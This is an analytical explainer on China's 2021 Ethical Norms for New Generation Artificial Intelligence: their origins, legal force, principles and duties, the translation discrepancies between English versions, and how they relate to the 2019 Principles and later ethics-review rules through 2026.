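# China's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (September 2021)

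## What are the Norms, who issued them, and are they binding?

The Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (新一代人工智能伦理规范, "the Norms") are a Chinese code of ethics for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses artificial intelligence (AI). An expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued them on 25 September 2021. The code is a few pages long, with 25 articles in six chapters. Article 3 lists six basic principles, and Articles 5 to 22 list eighteen specific duties. No article specifies a penalty.

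| Chapter | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | Aim, scope and the six principles |
| 2 | 5–9 | Five duties in management |
| 3 | 10–13 | Four duties in research and development |
| 4 | 14–17 | Four duties in supply |
| 5 | 18–22 | Five duties in use |
| 6 | 23–25 | Interpretation, further rules, entry into effect |

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) posted the full Chinese text the day after the release, in a notice titled *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). Article 2 defines the four kinds of activity broadly. Management covers strategic planning, making policies, regulations and technical standards, allocating resources, and supervision, so the Norms apply to the officials who regulate AI as well as the firms they regulate. Use covers purchase, consumption and operation, so the Norms also apply to a hospital that buys a diagnostic system and, on a plain reading, to anyone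 who talks to a chatbot.

### The 2017 Plan

According to the preamble, the Norms build on two earlier documents. One is a set of eight general principles that the same committee issued in June 2019 (the 2019 Principles), which the Norms are meant to work out in more detail. The other, which carries more authority, is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, released by the State Council, China's cabinet, on 20 July 2017.

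The Plan is mainly an industrial strategy. It aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 and set targets for the size of its core AI industry (more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030). It also set goals for AI ethics for the same three years, as translated into English by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) in *Full Translation*. By 2020, China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations for AI in some areas. By 2025, it was to have the beginnings of a system of laws, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess AI security. By 2030, that system was to be more complete.

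In a later section of the Plan, the State Council called for research into civil and criminal responsibility for AI, an ethical framework for collaboration between humans and machines, and a code of conduct for the design and development of AI products. The Norms most directly address the request for a code of conduct, and they go beyond it by also covering sellers, buyers and regulators. Article 3 makes humans ultimately responsible, but no article specifies which human is civilly or criminally liable for what.

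The Committee did not tie the Norms to either the 2020 or the 2025 deadline. They seem to fit best as a step towards the 2025 target, since they came nine months after the end of 2020 and the 2019 Principles already existed by then.

The Plan also helps explain why a science ministry sponsored a code of ethics. The State Council put the office responsible for carrying out the Plan inside MOST, and the ethical norms were one of the Plan's tasks. In October 2019 a vice-minister of science, Li Meng, listed creating the Committee and publishing its 2019 Principles among the ministry's steps to implement the Plan, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019).

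### The Committee and its chair

The National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee (the Committee) wrote the Norms. English sources also translate its Chinese name as the Governance Expert Committee, the National Governance Committee or the Committee on Professional Governance.

The Committee sits two steps below the State Council's Plan. In November 2017 MOST held a meeting to launch the Plan, and two bodies were formed there. Ben Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* describes them as a Promotion Office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and an advisory committee of 27 scientists, academics and executives. According to *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, by the legal scholars Weixing Shen and Liu, the Promotion Office later created the Committee, and MOST chose its members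 by inviting scholars of public administration, computer science and ethics.

Sources disagree slightly about when the Committee was formed. Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, and Xinmei Shen's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, a report for the *South China Morning Post*, both give February 2019. Shen and Liu give March, as did the Committee's chair, whom New America's *Translation* (2019) cites for the date. The decision to form the Committee may have been made at the Promotion Office's yearly work conference on 15 February 2019, and the Committee formed a few weeks later. This is a guess, and the exact date does not affect the Norms.

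When the Committee published its 2019 Principles it had seven members:

- Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the chair
- Li Renhan of Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun of Peking University
- Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com
- Yin Qi of Megvii, a company that makes facial recognition software

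In 2019, the state newspaper *China Daily* described the Committee as experts from universities and research institutions, omitting the two company executives (Zhang, *New principles in place for future AI growth*, 2019). Three months before the Norms appeared, the German think tank MERICS still counted seven members, including executives from JD.com and Megvii (*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, 2021). MERICS took the two seats as evidence that companies have a direct part in writing official guidance. The executives' presence matters for how one reads the Norms because the code covers their companies' products.

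Xue Lan is a public policy scholar, not a computer scientist. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught in Washington, and returned to China in 1996 to teach at Tsinghua, where he later ran the school of public administration. He is now dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, and his biography there also lists him as a counsellor to the State Council. He also sits on the 27-member advisory committee, so he connects the group that advises on AI strategy with the group that writes AI ethics norms.

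According to New America, Xue Lan described the Committee's formal task as researching policy recommendations on AI governance and finding areas for international cooperation. The Committee is therefore an advisory body with close ties to a ministry. It published the 2019 Principles in its own name, and only its name appears at the end of the Norms, although MOST announced them and posted them on its website.

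### Drafting and release

MOST devotes part of one sentence to how the Committee wrote the Norms, listing three stages: research on particular topics, concentrated drafting, and soliciting opinions. It also says the drafters took full account of public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness.

No earlier draft of the Norms appears to be public, nor does any record of whom the Committee consulted, for how long, or what they said. The 2019 Principles are somewhat better documented. The science minister announced a month ahead that the Committee was drafting them, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. The only evidence of a consultation on the Norms is the ministry's statement that one took place, so outsiders cannot tell which articles a company or ministry asked for, or which were softened at someone's request.

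Xue Lan presented the finished text on 25 September 2021 in Beijing, at the plenary session of that year's Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed conference on science and innovation. The organisers presented the Norms as one of five "major results". Li (2021), in *中关村论坛发布五项重大创新成果 北京连续四年蝉联全球科研城市首位*, lists the other four: a ranking of the world's leading research cities with Beijing in first place, an index comparing innovation centres, a refrigerator that can hold quantum computing equipment at a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and a superconducting chip whose quantum bits kept their state for 503 microseconds.

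In an interview with Schwarzman College, Xue Lan said the forum was chosen because it is the best-known event in China on technological innovation, with influence around the world, and a release there would spread the message most effectively. He said the message was meant for companies, which would get a clear standard to develop by, and for government departments, which would also find the standard useful.

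When the Norms were issued, the Chinese authorities had been acting against the market power of the country's largest internet companies since late 2020. Xinmei Shen's report presented the Norms as in line with that campaign, and Article 14, which forbids using data monopolies and platform monopolies to disrupt competition, fits that reading. But the Committee had already warned against both kinds of monopoly in its 2019 Principles, well over a year before the campaign began, so the timing is weak evidence that the campaign prompted the Norms.

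The Norms are more closely linked to data law. They appeared after the Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021 and before the Personal Information Protection Law, passed on 20 August, took effect on 1 November. Their privacy principle partly overlaps with this legislation, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought the principle read more like clauses from a data protection statute than like ethics.

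### Legal status

The last three articles settle most of what there is to settle about the Norms' legal force.

Article 23 names the Committee as the issuing body and makes it responsible for interpreting the Norms and guiding their implementation. It grants no power to investigate, hear complaints or issue orders. Under Article 24, government departments at every level, companies, universities, research institutes and associations may write more specific norms and measures based on the Norms. The verb is "may" (可), so an organisation that writes none is not in breach. Article 25 puts the Norms into effect on the day they were published and provides for revision as the economy, society and AI develop.

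Some of the Norms' wording sounds like law. Article 15 forbids the sale of AI products that fall short of quality standards, and Article 20 strictly forbids harm to national security or the public interest. But the document does not specify how to enforce the norms and mentions no punishments for violating them, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in the introduction to its translation (CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021)). The Chinese text confirms this. Article 3 calls for "accountability mechanisms" and tells people not to evade investigations into their responsibility, but it does not specify who would run the mechanisms or carry out the investigations.

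A person who breaks one of the stricter prohibitions may still face a penalty, because several of them repeat what Chinese law already forbids. For example, Article 14 bans the infringement of intellectual property, but someone who infringes a patent with an AI product is liable under patent law, and the Norms don't add to that liability.

Documents of this kind are usually called soft law, meaning official guidance that states what people should do but carries no legal penalty of its own. Shen and Liu classify the 2019 Principles as soft law, under "government opinions", which they define as nonmandatory guidance. The Norms belong in the same class because they come from the same Committee and have no stronger means of enforcement.

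Soft law can still change behaviour. Shen and Liu describe how this happens in China: companies adopt it voluntarily, parties refer to it in their contracts, industry bodies apply it among their members, and public opinion and competition put pressure on those who ignore it. Some soft law later becomes binding, as when a law refers to a technical standard and so makes it indirectly binding. Article 24 gives the Norms a similar way to become binding, since a university or company that turns them into internal rules can enforce those rules on its own staff. Unlike the Norms, the trial measures on ethics review that China's industry ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2026 have provisions on supervision and legal responsibility, as Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* reports.

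English-language databases differ on the status of the Norms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a catalogue of AI policies. Its entry, *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* (2021), correctly lists the Norms as active and non-binding. The entry repeats CSET's remark about enforcement almost word for word, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

Article 25 puts the Norms into effect "starting from the date of its publication", according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. Yet AGORA's entry, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), classifies the Norms as proposed but not yet enacted and warns that the text may change. A reader would wrongly conclude that China never finished a 2021 draft.

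The label is probably a simple error, since AGORA's entry for the Norms still awaits a check by a second editor. AGORA does not follow the defensible convention that soft law never counts as enacted. Its *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) marks the earlier Principles as enacted, though they are just as non-binding and have no clause on entry into effect. A third tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Code adopted* (2021), records the Norms as adopted on 25 September 2021.

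The same AGORA entry describes the Norms as applying primarily to the private sector rather than the government. This is also hard to reconcile with the text, because five of the eighteen duties concern management and Article 7 forbids the improper use of power over citizens and companies.

AGORA's warning about changes has some basis, since Article 25 provides for revision. But MOST's website still carried the 2021 wording in December 2024.

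## What do the six principles and eighteen duties ask?

The six principles in Article 3 apply to every AI activity, while each of the eighteen duties applies to one group. The third and fourth principles describe things a person could demand, but much of the first and sixth reads like a statement of good intentions.

### Welfare, fairness and privacy

The first principle, human welfare, requires people working with AI to respect human rights and shared human values, follow the ethics of their country or region, and put the public interest first. These requirements can conflict, as when a city wants a camera network for public safety and its residents don't. Article 3 has no rule for such cases, although "public interest first" (公共利益优先) seems to favour the city. The rest of the principle lists broad goals, such as sustainable development and harmony between humans and machines.

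The second principle, fairness, covers equal opportunity and a fair sharing of AI's benefits. Its one practical instruction is that suppliers should respect and help vulnerable and "special" groups (特殊群体) and offer them alternatives as needed. For example, a clinic that takes bookings through a voice assistant might keep a staffed desk for deaf patients. The English version that AGORA reproduces has "underrepresented groups" instead of "special groups", which changes the meaning, since a group can have special needs without being underrepresented.

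The third principle, privacy and security, is the closest to existing law. It calls for respecting people's rights to know about and consent to the use of their personal information. Anyone handling that information must follow the principles of "legality, propriety, necessity, and good faith", in CSET's translation. The Chinese phrase, 合法、正当、必要和诚信原则, appears verbatim in Article 5 of the Personal Information Protection Law, and the Committee very probably took it from there. Judging by the legislature's reports on the bill, lawmakers settled this wording only in August 2021, weeks before the Norms came out.

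The two texts differ after that phrase. Article 5 of the law bans handling personal information by misleading, defrauding or coercing people. The Norms ban illegally collecting or using it through means such as theft, tampering and leaks, and they add general bans on harming people's lawful data interests and infringing their privacy. The Norms therefore repeat only half of Article 5 and omit the half about deception, which is arguably more useful against an app whose vague consent screen hides what it collects.

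The Norms also mention consent without exceptions, whereas Article 13 of the law lists six grounds for handling personal information without consent. The Committee probably didn't intend to remove those exceptions, and a code of this kind could not do so.

### Human control

The fourth principle is called "controllability and trustworthiness", but its text deals only with control. Humans must have:

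- full power to make their own decisions
- the right to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides
- the right to leave an interaction with AI at any time
- the right to halt the operation of an AI system at any time

AI must also remain under human control at all times.

The two English translations differ on people's right to halt a system's operations. CSET's uses "terminate" and AGORA's uses "suspend". "Suspend" is correct, because the Chinese verb is 中止, both in the notice from the Ministry of Science and Technology and in a copy held by Sun Yat-sen University. China's Civil Code, which China Justice Observer (2020) publishes in Chinese and English, uses 中止 for a halt that can be reversed. Under Articles 527 and 528, a party to a contract may 中止 its own performance if it has definite evidence that the other side is losing the ability to perform, but it must resume if the other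 side provides security. Article 537 uses 终止 for rights and obligations that end permanently. Both words are pronounced *zhōngzhǐ*, which may explain the mistranslation.

The Chinese text of the Norms only lets people pause an AI system, but CSET's translation reads as if they could shut it down permanently. The difference matters little in an emergency, since pausing a system also stops the harm, but it matters more afterwards because Article 3 does not specify who decides whether the system restarts.

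AGORA's version has its own error at the end of the same principle, where it says AI must be under "meaningful human control". The Chinese is just "human control" (人类控制), as CSET has it. The longer phrase is familiar from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it usually implies that a person has the information and time to make a real decision. A clerk who approves 400 automated rejections an hour without opening any of them has some control over the system, but hardly meaningful control. The Chinese text doesn't set that standard, so citing the Norms as a Chinese endorsement of it would be a mistake.

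It is also unclear who holds these rights. The subject of the sentence is 人类 ("humans" or "humanity") rather than "users" or "each person". If every individual could halt any system, one passenger could stop the software that runs a metro line. A more sensible reading is that individuals may refuse or leave a service, and that whoever is responsible for a system must be able to halt it. The later duties support this reading, since under Article 16 users get an easy way to opt out of AI, while under Article 17 suppliers help "relevant parties" intervene in a system in accordance with laws and regulations.

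The right to refuse is limited too, because it covers only services. A police camera provides no service to the people who walk past it, so they cannot use this right to refuse it. Article 3 also does not guarantee that someone who turns down an AI service will get the same service from a human. The closest provision is the second principle's "alternatives", which are only for vulnerable and special groups.

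### Accountability and ethical literacy

Under the fifth principle, humans are always ultimately responsible, so a company cannot blame its algorithm for a decision. AGORA's translation calls humans the "ultimate liable subjects" and CSET's calls them "ultimately responsible entities". The Chinese term 责任主体 can be translated either way, but "liable" suggests legal liability, which the Norms cannot create.

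Under the sixth principle, ethical literacy, people should learn about AI ethics, spread that knowledge and join in discussions. They should also neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks. On a plain reading, a campaigner who overstates the dangers of AI departs from the Norms as much as a company that understates them.

### Bans and exhortations

Only five of the eighteen duties contain an explicit prohibition, meaning one of the words 不得 ("must not"), 禁止 ("forbid") or 严禁 ("strictly forbid").

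| Group | Article | Duty | Explicit prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 5 | Govern flexibly and realistically | – |
| | 6 | Follow AI rules and set an example | – |
| | 7 | Keep official powers within defined limits | Misusing power to harm lawful rights |
| | 8 | Monitor risks and give early warning | – |
| | 9 | Heed all stakeholders and encourage cooperation | – |
| Research and development | 10 | Review one's own work | – |
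| | 11 | Follow data law and improve data quality | – |
| | 12 | Make algorithms safer and more transparent | – |
| | 13 | Avoid bias and discrimination | – |
| Supply | 14 | Respect market rules | Disrupting competition through monopoly; infringing intellectual property |
| | 15 | Control quality | Selling substandard products |
| | 16 | Inform users and let them opt out | Obstructing users' equal access to AI |
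| | 17 | Prepare for failures and losses | – |
| Use | 18 | Assess AI before using it | – |
| | 19 | Avoid misuse and unintended harm | – |
| | 20 | Do not use AI illegally or maliciously | Using non-compliant AI; illegal activity; harming security or the public interest |
| | 21 | Report flaws and gaps in regulation | – |
| | 22 | Learn to use AI competently | – |

Chinese legislators do not use the three words as rising degrees of severity, although they look that way. Drafting rules that a commission of the national legislature issued in 2009, printed with a German translation as *Norm der Gesetzgebungstechnik (versuchsweise durchgeführt) (Teil 1)* (2019), treat 不得 and 禁止 as equally prohibitive. The choice between them is mostly grammatical, since 不得 generally goes with a stated subject and 禁止 with none. Under the same rules, drafters should stop using 严禁 ("strictly forbid") in laws altogether,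 but Article 20 of the Norms uses it twice. The rules do not bind the Committee, which was not writing a law, but they suggest that 严禁 adds emphasis and does not mark a separate legal category.

The other thirteen duties are mostly strings of verbs such as "strengthen", "improve" and "avoid". The Norms never use 应当, the usual statutory word for an obligation. Its shorter form, 应 ("should"), appears in only two duties, Articles 16 and 21. Article 10 is a borderline case because its instruction to researchers not to do AI research that violates ethics uses only the plain negative 不.

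### Duties of regulators and developers

Article 7 is unusual in a code of AI ethics because it restricts regulators. Those who manage AI must define the limits of their powers and the procedures for using them. They must respect people's privacy, freedom, dignity and safety, and must not misuse power in ways that harm the lawful rights of individuals or organisations.

However, it covers only the powers involved in managing AI. A police officer who searches a face recognition database is operating an AI product, which makes the officer a user under Article 2. The officer's duties are therefore those in Articles 18 to 22, which do not mention official power.

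Article 12, the main technical duty, requires developers to improve the transparency, explainability, understandability, reliability and controllability of algorithms, and to make systems more resilient and resistant to interference. They are then to "gradually" (逐步) make AI verifiable, auditable, supervisable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy. Pi (2023), in *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability*, quotes the first part and summarises it as "AI should be explainable". This is slightly too strong, because Article 12 requires explainability to improve but sets no minimum level, and the part Pi leaves out has no deadline.

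Pi also gives a plausible reason for such caution, which is that rigid explainability requirements could hold back a developing technology and burden businesses.

Article 12 lets developers make AI predictable and supervisable "gradually", which fits awkwardly with the fourth principle, that AI must always be under human control. It is hard to see how people can fully control a system that they cannot yet predict or supervise. The two provisions are compatible if control means little more than being able to switch the system off, but if it means steering what the system does, developers must guarantee immediately what Article 12 lets them work towards.

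Article 13 says that when developers collect data and develop algorithms, they should strengthen ethics review (examination of a project by a committee that can approve it, require changes or reject it), consider people's differing needs and avoid possible bias. They should "strive" (努力) for systems that are inclusive, fair and non-discriminatory. The article does not list protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. It also gives no test for bias, so a developer could pick whichever measure of fairness its system passes.

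In AGORA's English version, Article 10 calls for researchers to carry out "self-censorship", which is misleading. The Chinese term, 自我审查, can mean that, but 审查 is also the word translated as "review" in Article 13's "ethics review", and "self-review" fits the context better.

### Duties of suppliers and users

Article 14 bans suppliers from using data or platform monopolies to disrupt competition, but it does not ban having a monopoly. It also bans infringing intellectual property "by any means", which could cover a company that trains a model on copied books, but only if copyright law treats the copying as infringement.

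Article 16 is probably the easiest duty to check, because an inspector could open an app and see whether it has a notice about AI and a way to turn the AI off. Suppliers should tell users clearly that a product contains AI and label what it can and cannot do. They should also give users a simple way to choose or leave the "AI mode", and must not obstruct users' equal access to AI.

Under Article 17, suppliers are to monitor their systems, respond to feedback, guard against systemic failures and be ready to help others intervene. They are also to draw up plans or measures for compensating losses, which is weaker than a duty to pay. Under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, by contrast, an organisation whose handling of personal information causes harm must pay damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

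Of the duties on users, Article 19 requires the most care. Users should understand what a product is suitable for and what harm it can do. They should also respect other parties' right not to use AI and avoid unintentionally damaging other people's lawful interests. Good intentions don't excuse such damage, so users have to think about side effects in advance.

Article 20 covers deliberate wrongdoing. Besides illegal uses, it forbids the use of AI products that do not conform to ethics or to technical standards, so a legal product can still fall under the ban. The article does not specify whose ethics count, or how an ordinary buyer would find out that a product does not conform.

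### An invented example: a CV-screening system

Suppose a software firm builds a system that ranks CVs and sells it to a logistics company. The firm trained the system on ten years of past hiring decisions, and the system gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment, including many women who took time off to raise children. One of these women applies for a job and receives an automatic rejection.

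The city officials who oversee recruitment technology have the management duties. Under Article 8, they should monitor and assess risks like this one. Article 7 limits how they do this, so they should not use an inspection of the firm to collect applicants' files for some other purpose.

The software firm has two sets of duties because it both develops and sells the system. As developer, it should have checked whether its training data would lead the system to penalise career gaps (Article 13), and it should make the rankings easier to explain and trace (Article 12). As seller, it should monitor the product's quality (Article 15), tell the logistics company that the rankings come from AI and where they are unreliable (Article 16), and have a plan for failures and losses (Article 17).

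The logistics company is the user. It should evaluate the system before relying on it (Article 18), find out whether it suits the task and whom it might harm (Article 19), report the problem to the software firm once it notices it (Article 21), and make sure its recruiters know how to operate the system (Article 22). If the rankings amount to illegal discrimination, Article 20 forbids the company from using them.

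### What protects the applicant?

The applicant's role is harder to classify. Article 2 defines use as mainly the purchase, consumption and operation of AI products and services, and she neither bought the system nor operated it. She arguably "consumed" an AI service by uploading her CV, but the service was for the employer. The word "mainly" leaves some room for a wider definition. Still, the most natural reading is that the logistics company is the user, so the company gets the notice and the opt-out under Article 16. That article does not require anyone to tell the applicant that software rejected her.

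Article 3 helps her somewhat more, because its principles are not only for users. The second principle calls for equal opportunity and for protecting the lawful rights of all parties concerned. The third clearly covers her, because her CV is personal information. The fourth gives "humans" the right to refuse a service that AI provides, but the difficulty is again that the service is the employer's.

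The first half of Article 19 has a similar problem. It protects the right not to *use* AI, but she wants an employer not to use AI on her. The second half fits better, because it says users should avoid unintentionally harming the lawful interests of "others" (他人), which plainly includes her. This seems to be the best protection the duties offer her, but it is weak because the verb is only "avoid", and the article gives her no right to an explanation, to a human reviewer or to complain to anyone.

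The Personal Information Protection Law would protect her better once it came into force. The logistics company would have to tell her why and how it was processing her information (Article 17) and assess the impact before using automated decision-making (Article 55). Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results fair. It also lets her demand an explanation of any such decision that has a major effect on her rights and interests, as losing a job opportunity plausibly does, and refuse the decision if it was made solely by automated means. For serious violations, Article 66 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

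The applicant can refuse a decision only if it was made "solely" by automated means. If a recruiter looks at each ranking and confirms the rejection, the company can argue that a human made the decision and that she has no right to refuse it. She could probably still ask for an explanation, and if the company turned her down, Article 50 would let her sue.

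## How do the Norms relate to the 2019 Principles and to later ethics review rules?

The 2019 Principles are eight short paragraphs addressed to everyone involved in developing AI. They rarely specify whether a regulator, a laboratory or a seller should act on a given sentence. The Norms keep most of this content and divide much of it among managers, developers, suppliers and users.

| 2019 Principle | Main successors in the Norms | Main change |
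|---|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | Human welfare (Article 3); Articles 19 and 20 | Weaker wording on the abuse of AI |
| Fairness and justice | Fairness (Article 3); Article 13 | "Eliminate" bias becomes "avoid" bias |
| Inclusivity and sharing | Fairness (Article 3); Article 14 | A warning about monopolies becomes a prohibition on suppliers |
| Respect for privacy | Privacy and security (Article 3); Articles 11 and 16 | No mechanism for withdrawing consent |
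| Security and controllability | Controllability and trustworthiness (Article 3); Article 12 | New rights to refuse, leave and halt AI |
| Shared responsibility | Accountability (Article 3); Articles 16 and 20 | Humans are ultimately responsible |
| Open collaboration | Article 9 | Becomes a duty of managers |
| Agile governance | Articles 5 and 8 | Becomes a duty of managers; future AI drops out |

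### How the principles became duties

Article 12 repeats, nearly unchanged, the 2019 call for AI to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and "gradually" auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. In 2021 the Committee added that AI should also become understandable, verifiable and predictable.

Agile governance suits managers, since it means adjusting rules as the technology changes and catching risks early. Open collaboration suits them less well, because the 2019 Principles, in the translation on Stanford University's DigiChina website, call for coordination between governments, companies, universities, social organisations and the public. Article 9 of the Norms calls only on managers to encourage such exchanges, so a laboratory that does not share its safety findings breaches none of the four duties on developers.

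The 2019 Principles said AI development should "avoid data and platform monopolies". Article 14 of the Norms is stricter, since it is a firm prohibition, but narrower, since it covers only the use of such monopolies to disrupt competition.

Two other provisions became weaker. The 2019 Principles call for eliminating bias at every stage from data collection to application, while Article 13 of the Norms calls on developers to avoid it when they collect data and develop algorithms. The 2019 Principles also prohibit abuse (滥用) and malicious use (恶用) of AI. The Norms still prohibit malicious use (Article 20) but only tell users to avoid abuse (Article 19). The practical effect is probably small, because Article 20 also forbids illegal uses and harm to the public interest.

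### What the Norms added and left out

The Norms add rights to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and halt a system. The 2019 Principles mention a "right to choose" only in the paragraph on personal data. They also call for clear responsibilities among developers, users and others, but they do not include the Norms' rule that humans are always ultimately responsible.

The Norms add ethical literacy as a principle. The 2019 Principles promote education about AI, but as a way to narrow the digital divide. The limits on official power in Article 7, the ban on infringing intellectual property in Article 14, and the emergency and compensation plans in Article 17 have no 2019 counterpart.

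In 2019 the Committee wanted to improve vulnerable groups' ability to adapt to AI. The Norms instead ask suppliers to offer these groups alternatives where needed, which puts more of the burden on suppliers.

The most notable omission from the Norms concerns advanced AI. The 2019 Principles call for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future, and for ensuring that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. Under Article 8 of the Norms, the nearest equivalent, managers should study the potential risks of AI's development, monitor them and give early warning, but the article doesn't mention more advanced systems or long-term research. A regulator could read "potential risks" broadly enough to include those from more advanced systems, but the article doesn't require this.

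The Norms also omit the 2019 Principles' call for better ways to withdraw permission to use personal data. The Committee may have thought it unnecessary because Article 15 of the Personal Information Protection Law, passed five weeks earlier, lets people withdraw consent.

A less obvious loss affects people like the job applicant in the CV-screening example. Under the 2019 Principles, those applying AI should ensure "the human right to know" and give notice of possible risks and effects. That duty arguably covers someone an employer's software rejects, because it isn't limited to users. Article 16 of the Norms calls for notice only to users.

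### Ethics review from 2021 to 2025

The Norms mention ethics review once, in Article 13, and don't specify who should carry it out or what happens if a project fails the review. Those details came from a separate series of documents, which began before the Norms.

On 28 July 2021, two months before the Norms, a department of MOST published draft guidelines on ethics across science and technology. According to CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, the draft called for reviews of research that could endanger human life, social stability, privacy or the environment. AGORA's entry under the same title adds that universities and businesses would have to set up review committees for high-risk AI work.

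The final version closely resembled the draft but carried far more authority, because the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it in March 2022 (Xinhua, *China releases guidelines to strengthen governance over ethics in science, technology*, 2022). These 2022 Opinions call for "agile governance", a term the Committee had also used in both of its texts.

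The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies then issued trial measures for ethics review, which took effect on 1 December 2023. They cover research on people and animals as well as AI. An organisation working on AI must have a review committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including people of different sexes and people from outside the organisation. Decisions need the support of two thirds of those present.

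Article 3 of the 2023 measures may give the Norms some indirect force. It requires researchers to comply with "science and technology ethics norms" (科技伦理规范) as well as laws and regulations, and Article 46 lets anyone report a violation of such norms. The measures don't specify which norms qualify, so a review committee could reasonably include the 2021 Norms, although there seems to be no public example of one doing so.

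In August 2025 MIIT published a draft of separate rules for AI, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The draft would have required committees only in organisations with "the necessary prerequisites", and none of its five review criteria covered privacy.

### The 2026 Review Measures

The final rules from MIIT and nine other bodies are dated 20 March 2026, and MIIT announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Under Article 37, they took effect on the day of issue, apparently two weeks before the announcement.

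The 2026 Review Measures mainly cover research and development that may create ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order or health. They are much narrower than the Norms, which also apply to sellers, buyers and regulators.

Under Article 9 of the new ethics review rules, which refers back to the 2023 measures, whether an organisation must set up a committee depends on whether its research is ethically sensitive. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an English translation, overstates this duty by describing committees as compulsory for all companies and universities that develop AI. An organisation without a suitable committee can send its project to an outside service centre.

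An applicant must describe the algorithms, data sources, funding and expected users, and submit a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the meeting. The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, require changes or reject it, but may extend the deadline in complex cases. An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

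The middle outcome in the Chinese text is 修改后再审, "review again after modification", so a team that receives this decision must return to the committee before it can proceed. Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification", which leaves out the second review.

The committee normally reviews an approved project again at least every 12 months and can suspend or terminate it. Article 3 of the Norms, by contrast, refers only to "humans" halting a system and doesn't name a specific body.

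Three kinds of development need a second examination by outside experts, whom a provincial authority or a national ministry convenes:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

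The 2023 list already included the same three activities, along with four from biology and medicine. The experts have 30 days to respond, and follow-up reviews normally take place at least every six months. However, Article 26 lets developers skip the second examination if another approval or registration scheme, such as the one for generative AI services, already checks ethics compliance. This could exempt many chatbots, which might otherwise fall into the category on public opinion.

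In the CV-screening example, the software firm would need a review if its project carried ethical risks that the measures cover, and the committee would ask how the firm had chosen its training data. The project would probably not need outside experts, since hiring decisions don't usually endanger safety or health. The logistics company would not need a review just to use the finished product.

Article 32 sets no fines of its own but refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other rules. A firm that mishandles personal data during a project can therefore be fined under the Personal Information Protection Law. The penalty for only skipping the review is less clear. The 2023 measures, which fill gaps in the 2026 ones, make starting without approval a punishable violation, but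 they also leave the penalty to other laws.

Under the measures, MOST coordinates ethics supervision across all of science, while MIIT leads on AI with other departments and interprets them. The two ministries jointly maintain the list of activities that need outside experts. In 2023 MOST published the list and interpreted the rules, so MIIT has taken over part of MOST's role.

### Did the review criteria come from the Norms?

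Article 15 of the 2026 Review Measures has six criteria, and five of them correspond to principles in the Norms.

| Principle in the Norms | Criterion in the 2026 Review Measures | What the committee examines |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | Human well-being | Scientific and social value; balance of risks and benefits |
| Fairness | Fairness and justice | Training data; safeguards against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" |
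| Controllability and trustworthiness | Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness; users' ability to intervene; emergency plans |
| Accountability | Traceable responsibility | Logs; staff qualifications |
| Privacy and security | Privacy protection | Safeguards for private data |
| – | Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of purpose, workings and risks |
| Ethical literacy | – | – |

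The Norms already included transparency, but as one of the developers' duties in Article 12. Literacy, by contrast, is no longer a test for a project and appears instead in Article 7 of the measures, which covers public education.

The Norms and the review criteria share headings but differ in some of what they cover. Under "controllability", the Norms give people the right to refuse or leave an AI service. The criteria contain no right to refuse, and a review committee instead checks whether users can control and intervene in a system's basic operations. Under "accountability", the Norms hold humans ultimately responsible, while the committee checks for logs that would help trace a fault. The criteria are easier to check than the Norms.

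The 2026 Review Measures do not appear to derive from the Norms. Article 1 names the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 measures as their legal basis, and the text never mentions the Norms. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), likewise describes the 2026 measures as extending the existing science ethics framework and adapting its general review rules to AI.

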